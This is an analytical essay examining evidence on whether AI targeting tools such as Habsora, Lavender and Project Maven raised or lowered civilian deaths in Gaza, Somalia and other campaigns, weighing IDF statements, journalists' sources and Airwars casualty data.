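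The IDF's main objection is that the film's interviewees did not see enough of the targeting process. In i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), it argued that an intelligence soldier might remember an early estimate of how many civilians were near a target without knowing what precautions planners added later. A military official told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had worked in the first. The IDF also complained that the filmmakers had refused to give it a copy, and that the film's accounts of strikes contain no specific targets, dates, places or casualty figures. This last complaint is serious because without a date and place, nobody can match an interviewee's account to an incident in Airwars' archive and see who died.

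The official's claim that the interviewees had all worked in the same one of the seven stages is weaker, because it is hard to reconcile with what the IDF had said two weeks earlier. On 11 September, the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the military at all, or in what capacity.

The Guardian disputes the IDF's description of its interviewees. It says some took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). It says it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. According to the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Guardian also called the portrayal of all 24 as junior officers "false" and said its work drew on more than 100 sources. If the Guardian is right about the final approvals,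 the IDF's main objection fails for those witnesses, though readers still have to trust the newspaper about who they are.

### How the IDF says it limits harm

Besides trying to discredit witnesses, the IDF maintains that software only assists the people who choose and approve targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* says these people include air force specialists and military lawyers. The IDF finds it perverse to treat its estimates of civilian deaths as evidence of indifference. It argues that the laws of war require commanders to make these estimates and that planners can't reduce harm they haven't forecast.

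Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert quoted by The Jerusalem Post, gives an example of how such a forecast could save lives. A planner wants to hit a building with another building on one side and open ground on the other. Striking the side facing the neighbours would put their building within the blast area, but attacking from another direction can make the blast face the open ground instead. A smaller or more accurate weapon may reduce the danger further. Software can compare these options quickly, and the planner can choose the one with the lowest forecast of civilian deaths that still destroys the target. The IDF lists the angle of attack among its precautions, along with timing and the use of fuses that set off a bomb underground to contain the blast.

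Rott's planner changes the angle of the strike, which protects people next door but not those inside the target building. Most of the women and children in Airwars' record died in incidents that hit residential buildings. The IDF could save people inside by waiting until the targeted man had left his family. According to Abraham's sources, the army instead used its tracking software to strike men when they were with their families.

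The IDF also says that it called off lawful attacks to spare civilians, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared near the target. Defence officials told Ynet that they had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because the expected harm was disproportionate or hostages might be present. These accounts show that the checks could stop a strike. But the officials are anonymous, like the soldiers in *NAZA*, and "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how many targets they approved over the same period.

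The IDF accuses Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals and schools, building tunnels under nearly all of Gaza and forcibly preventing civilians from leaving combat zones. If a command post lies under an apartment block, even a commander with perfect intelligence must choose between harming civilians and leaving the post alone. This is a strong defence of strikes on tunnels and rocket stores, but a weaker defence of strikes on a junior member asleep at home if the army could have attacked him elsewhere.

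The Times reported that officers often lacked the time or resources for certain ways of assessing casualties, and the IDF agreed that this happened in "certain phases of the conflict". Critics also said that the IDF sometimes used the evacuation rate of a whole neighbourhood to estimate how many people were in danger. The IDF called this picture "partial and flawed" and said that its methods had been highly accurate, but published no figures.

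Such a shortcut would underestimate the number of people in buildings where families had gathered. Suppose 40 people normally live in a building and three-quarters of the neighbourhood has left. The shortcut gives an estimate of 10 people, which is within a limit of 20. But if relatives from other streets have moved in because the building seemed safe, 60 people may be inside. Airwars thinks many families gathered like this in October 2023, so the shortcut could have produced the lowest estimates, relative to the true number, for some of the most crowded buildings.

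### The argument about the supply of targets

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the most developed case that AI raised the death toll, while accepting that it may have made individual strikes more accurate. The argument begins with a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 by 10 November. Ben Daniel argues that AI made up the shortfall in targets, and that without it Israel's leaders could not have carried out the destruction they wanted on such a scale.

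Abraham reported that the commander of Unit 8200 had argued in a 2021 book, published under a pen name, for a machine to speed up finding and approving targets, because people were a "bottleneck". The Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald found that the pre-war target bank ran low and that Habsora refilled it fast enough for the bombing to continue without a break. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to dispute using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

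Software appears to have sustained the pace of bombing without increasing it. The air force struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days, when it could still draw on targets it had prepared before the war. It struck about 13,500 over the next 33 days, or about 410 a day. If Habsora had added the 100 targets a day that Kochavi described, it would have supplied 3,300 of those 13,500, or about a quarter. Lavender's 37,000 names could have covered the rest several times over, but nobody has published how many of the strikes came from either system.

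Netanyahu told Halevi "I don't care about targets" and ordered the army to bring down buildings, according to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites. This complicates the argument, because a government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily from a poorer list of targets, and perhaps hit more people with no connection to Hamas. Ben Daniel replies that the army needed targets to make the bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. That is plausible for an army with lawyers in its approval process, but it is a judgement about what Israeli commanders would have refused to do without them.

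The IDF says that the laws of war set no limit on the number of lawful strikes, so criticism based on totals is "superficial and misleading". Ben Daniel reads the law similarly but objects that it examines attacks one at a time and so misses the combined effect of thousands. Under either view, a military could obey the rules for every strike and still kill far more civilians because it had more targets.

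The soldiers' testimony is good evidence of how long an officer spent on a name, how many civilians he was allowed to endanger, and whether his superiors pressed him for more targets. The officers could not know how many people would have died if analysts had compiled the lists by hand under the same orders. The IDF could reduce this uncertainty, but i24NEWS reports that the military has not yet said how often officers overrode the software's recommendations, or how many civilians and combatants died in the disputed strikes.

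## Comparisons that could show what AI changed

The number of civilians killed in a bombing campaign equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Targeting software can raise the number of strikes while lowering the average deaths per strike. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working by hand find enough targets for 100 strikes, which kill an average of 10 civilians each, or 1,000 in total. With software, the same army finds enough targets for 1,000 strikes, which kill an average of five civilians each, or 5,000 in total. Deaths per strike have halved, but total deaths are five times higher. The software would have had to cut deaths per strike by 90 per cent to keep the total at 1,000.

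Airwars' total for October 2023 is the product of those two numbers, so it bears mainly on claims about their product. It is strong evidence against the Israeli argument that civilian harm in Gaza was in line with other recent air campaigns. It also refutes the IDF's claim of "minimal harm to those not involved" if "minimal" means small, but not if it means the least harm possible given the targets the IDF chose. The total can't refute the claims that software helped analysts make fewer mistakes or that each strike would have killed more people without it. Critics who claim that AI raised the toll also need other evidence.

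Researchers would need a list of every strike to test those claims, including strikes that harmed no civilians, which Airwars leaves out of its Gaza archive. The IDF has announced some running totals, such as 6,000 bombs in the first week, but Airwars notes that the IDF has released no reliable data on munitions for the whole war. Even complete bomb counts would not show the number of strikes, because one strike can use several bombs.

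Researchers would also need to know which strikes began with a recommendation from Habsora or a name from Lavender. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead. If software mostly finds militants' homes while analysts mostly find rocket launchers in fields, the strikes that used AI will kill more civilians however good the software is. A fair comparison would match strikes on the same kind of target, with similar weapons and the same limit on expected civilian deaths.

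The hardest thing to establish is what the IDF would have bombed without the software. Comparing matched strikes with and without AI could show whether it changed the harm per strike, but not how many strikes happened only because of it. The IDF could get a rough answer by giving analysts the intelligence it held on a particular day in October 2023, having them compile a target list by hand, and comparing that list with the one it used.

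### The IDF's strike videos

Airwars and Sky News studied a larger set of videos that includes the clips Israeli forces released in the first month of the war. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, the IDF posted videos of 1,219 strikes between 7 October 2023 and 31 August 2024. Most are grainy and give no clear location. Airwars could locate only 72 of the strikes, and the 17 that it matched to incidents in its archive killed at least 448 civilians, including at least 204 children.

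One video shows a strike on al-Taj, a seven-storey residential building in Gaza City, on 25 October 2023. The IDF said it was attacking a Hamas tunnel. The strike killed 101 civilians. The IDF published the footage as a success, so the bombs presumably landed where it aimed them. If so, the strike had high weapon accuracy but discriminated very poorly between civilians and military targets.

Two relatives of the dead said the IDF gave no warning. Dearbhla Minogue, a lawyer with the Global Legal Action Network, argued that a tunnel "is not going anywhere", so the army had no reason to strike before evacuating the building. The IDF rejected Airwars' claims in general but did not answer Sky News' questions about a warning. If Minogue is right, the army could have hit the same target with the same weapons and killed far fewer people.

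The 17 strikes are not a representative sample. They make up 1.4 per cent of the strikes shown and 24 per cent of those Airwars located, but neither figure is the share of Israeli strikes that killed civilians. The IDF chose which strikes to publish. Airwars could locate only those with recognisable surroundings, and could match them only to civilian-harm incidents it had already researched. The 17 strikes killed an average of 26 civilians each, nearly three times the average for lethal incidents in October 2023. Strikes with many victims probably leave more evidence for researchers to match. The IDF has not said whether software recommended any of the 17 targets.

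### The May 2021 war in Gaza

Israel's May 2021 campaign in Gaza is a closer comparison than Mosul or Raqqa because the place, the army and the main enemy are the same. Airwars also has names for many of the victims in both Gaza wars. According to Airwars, a civilian killed in an air strike died alongside an average of eight relatives in May 2021, compared with 14 in October 2023.

The earlier war doesn't provide a baseline without AI, because Habsora and Unit 8200's tool for finding militants both date from 2021. The presence of such software therefore can't explain the rise from eight to 14. Heavier reliance on it might, but so might the looser limits on civilian deaths or the crowding of families into shared homes.

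Israel's 2014 war in Gaza came before Habsora and would be a better baseline. Researchers would still have to allow for nine years of other changes, including changes in weapons and the rules for strikes.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

One Airwars analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven reached American special forces there in December 2017. Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to find possible targets in drone footage and other surveillance. The December 2017 date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

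The table's strike and casualty figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version the Intercept published. Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
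| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Airwars' archive for Somalia includes strikes with no reported civilian harm, so we can separate the number of strikes from the harm per strike. Strikes rose 2.4-fold and deaths per strike rose by about a third, roughly tripling the deaths. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

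The higher rate could easily be due to chance, because the difference amounts to only a few strikes. In the earlier period, about nine of 64 strikes, or one in seven, were harmful, and four more would have raised that share to one in five.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but it is weaker than the claim that Maven increased harm. Readers could easily think the Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, makes the stronger claim.

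Looser rules are an obvious alternative cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically", and that the military then made strikes it would not have made before.

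The number of strikes was also rising before Maven arrived. SpaceWar dates the surge in Somalia to April 2017. In a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count, now in Airwars' archive, strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year in office, and most of that year came before Maven. The Intercept's 2026 article also mentions that lower-ranking officers gained the authority to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

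The looser rules therefore covered the last nine months of Airwars' earlier period and all of its later one. Comparing strikes from April through November 2017 with those from the two years after Maven arrived would hold the rules roughly constant, though the first group would be small.

Without such a comparison, the data fit opposite accounts of Maven. Suppose the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike, from 0.39 to 0.78, and Maven cut that rate by a third, to the observed 0.52. Maven would then have made each strike less deadly. But the rate would also be 0.52 if the rules had no effect on deaths per strike and Maven raised them by a third.

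Maven's known design and early performance give little reason to assume it made strikes safer. According to Manson, its first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the programme first trained its models on drone footage from there. Inside Story's review of her book says that the programme's creators mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Palantir, which now supplies Maven's main software platform, told Airwars and the Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians".

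The US military's own casualty figures would have been no use for this test. In 2019, The Intercept reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over ten years. By that count, it distinguished civilians from combatants almost perfectly with or without Maven, so the figures could hardly have shown an improvement.

### Which strikes used AI

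The Somalia analysis compares time periods because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's article, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Even the military may be unable to do this.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

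Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and the Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the military had little basis for the first, and it cannot separate AI-assisted strikes from others. Its strike records would then give it no basis for saying that AI made strikes safer.

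A single case occasionally suggests what would have happened without the software. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

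If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat. If Maven had missed the vehicle, the three men would probably have got home safely. But one case can't establish how often this happens, or how often Maven has stopped soldiers from attacking the wrong vehicle.

Comparisons will become harder as strikes without AI disappear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Researchers studying that campaign would have few unassisted strikes for comparison and would have to use earlier wars, in which the rules, weapons and enemies were different.

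### The Israeli database of dead fighters

Israeli military intelligence keeps a classified database of people it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the database held 47,653 names. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If all the others were civilians, they made up 83 per cent of the dead, or about five civilians for every fighter.

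The "at least" in the headline is too strong. The magazine's sources said the true number of fighters killed was probably higher, because the database omits fighters nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the true number were twice what the database lists, the civilian share would be 66 per cent. Deaths missing from the ministry's count could raise the share again if most of those people were civilians.

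The IDF confirmed that the database exists and did not at first dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not explain why. Its departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had said in January 2025 that Israel had killed 20,000 militants. Even by that count, 62 per cent of the 53,000 people killed would be civilians. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that some of the army's higher totals probably came from an older database that had no list of names.

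These figures are more direct evidence of discrimination between fighters and civilians than Airwars' archive is, because they include fighters who died in strikes that harmed no civilians. But they can't isolate the effect of AI. They cover 19 months of air strikes, shelling and ground fighting, and don't separate people killed because of software from people killed in other ways.

A very high civilian share of deaths is not a sign of AI, because it also occurred in Srebrenica and Rwanda, where the killers had no AI targeting software. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program said that, among the conflicts it has tracked since 1989, civilians made up a larger share of the dead than in Gaza only in those two places and in the siege of Mariupol.

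The IDF could, however, test Lavender's identification accuracy by checking how many of the people it targeted because of a Lavender score appear among the database's 47,653 names. It could then compare the error rate with the 10 per cent that Abraham's sources reported. Sources said the list came from the armed groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. The test would be circular if analysts had used Lavender's results to add names to the database.

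### Errors along a chain of AI tools

Another argument against AI targeting concerns how the tools work together. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute and published in July 2026, follows a fictional man called Christo through the six stages of an attack. Software translates part of his text message as "launching soon", and no human translator is available to check. Another program rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of 10. An analyst with three minutes to review the evidence accepts the score.

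Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that each tool has its own flaws, which carry over to the next. If a chain has five steps, each right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 59 per cent of the time.

But people can also catch errors along the way. In Khlaaf's own example, an Israeli translation tool confused "payment" with "payload" and so put people on a target list, but somebody caught the mistake. Targeting by hand also relies on a series of informants, translators and analysts, whose errors can build on one another.

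The argument that errors compound does not rest on measurements of a real targeting chain. Airwars calls its story fictional and simplified, though it says advanced militaries use the technology it describes. Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 per cent but named no source. To measure whether errors compound, researchers would have to follow a sample of real targets through every stage, recording where each mistake was made and whether anyone caught it before the strike.
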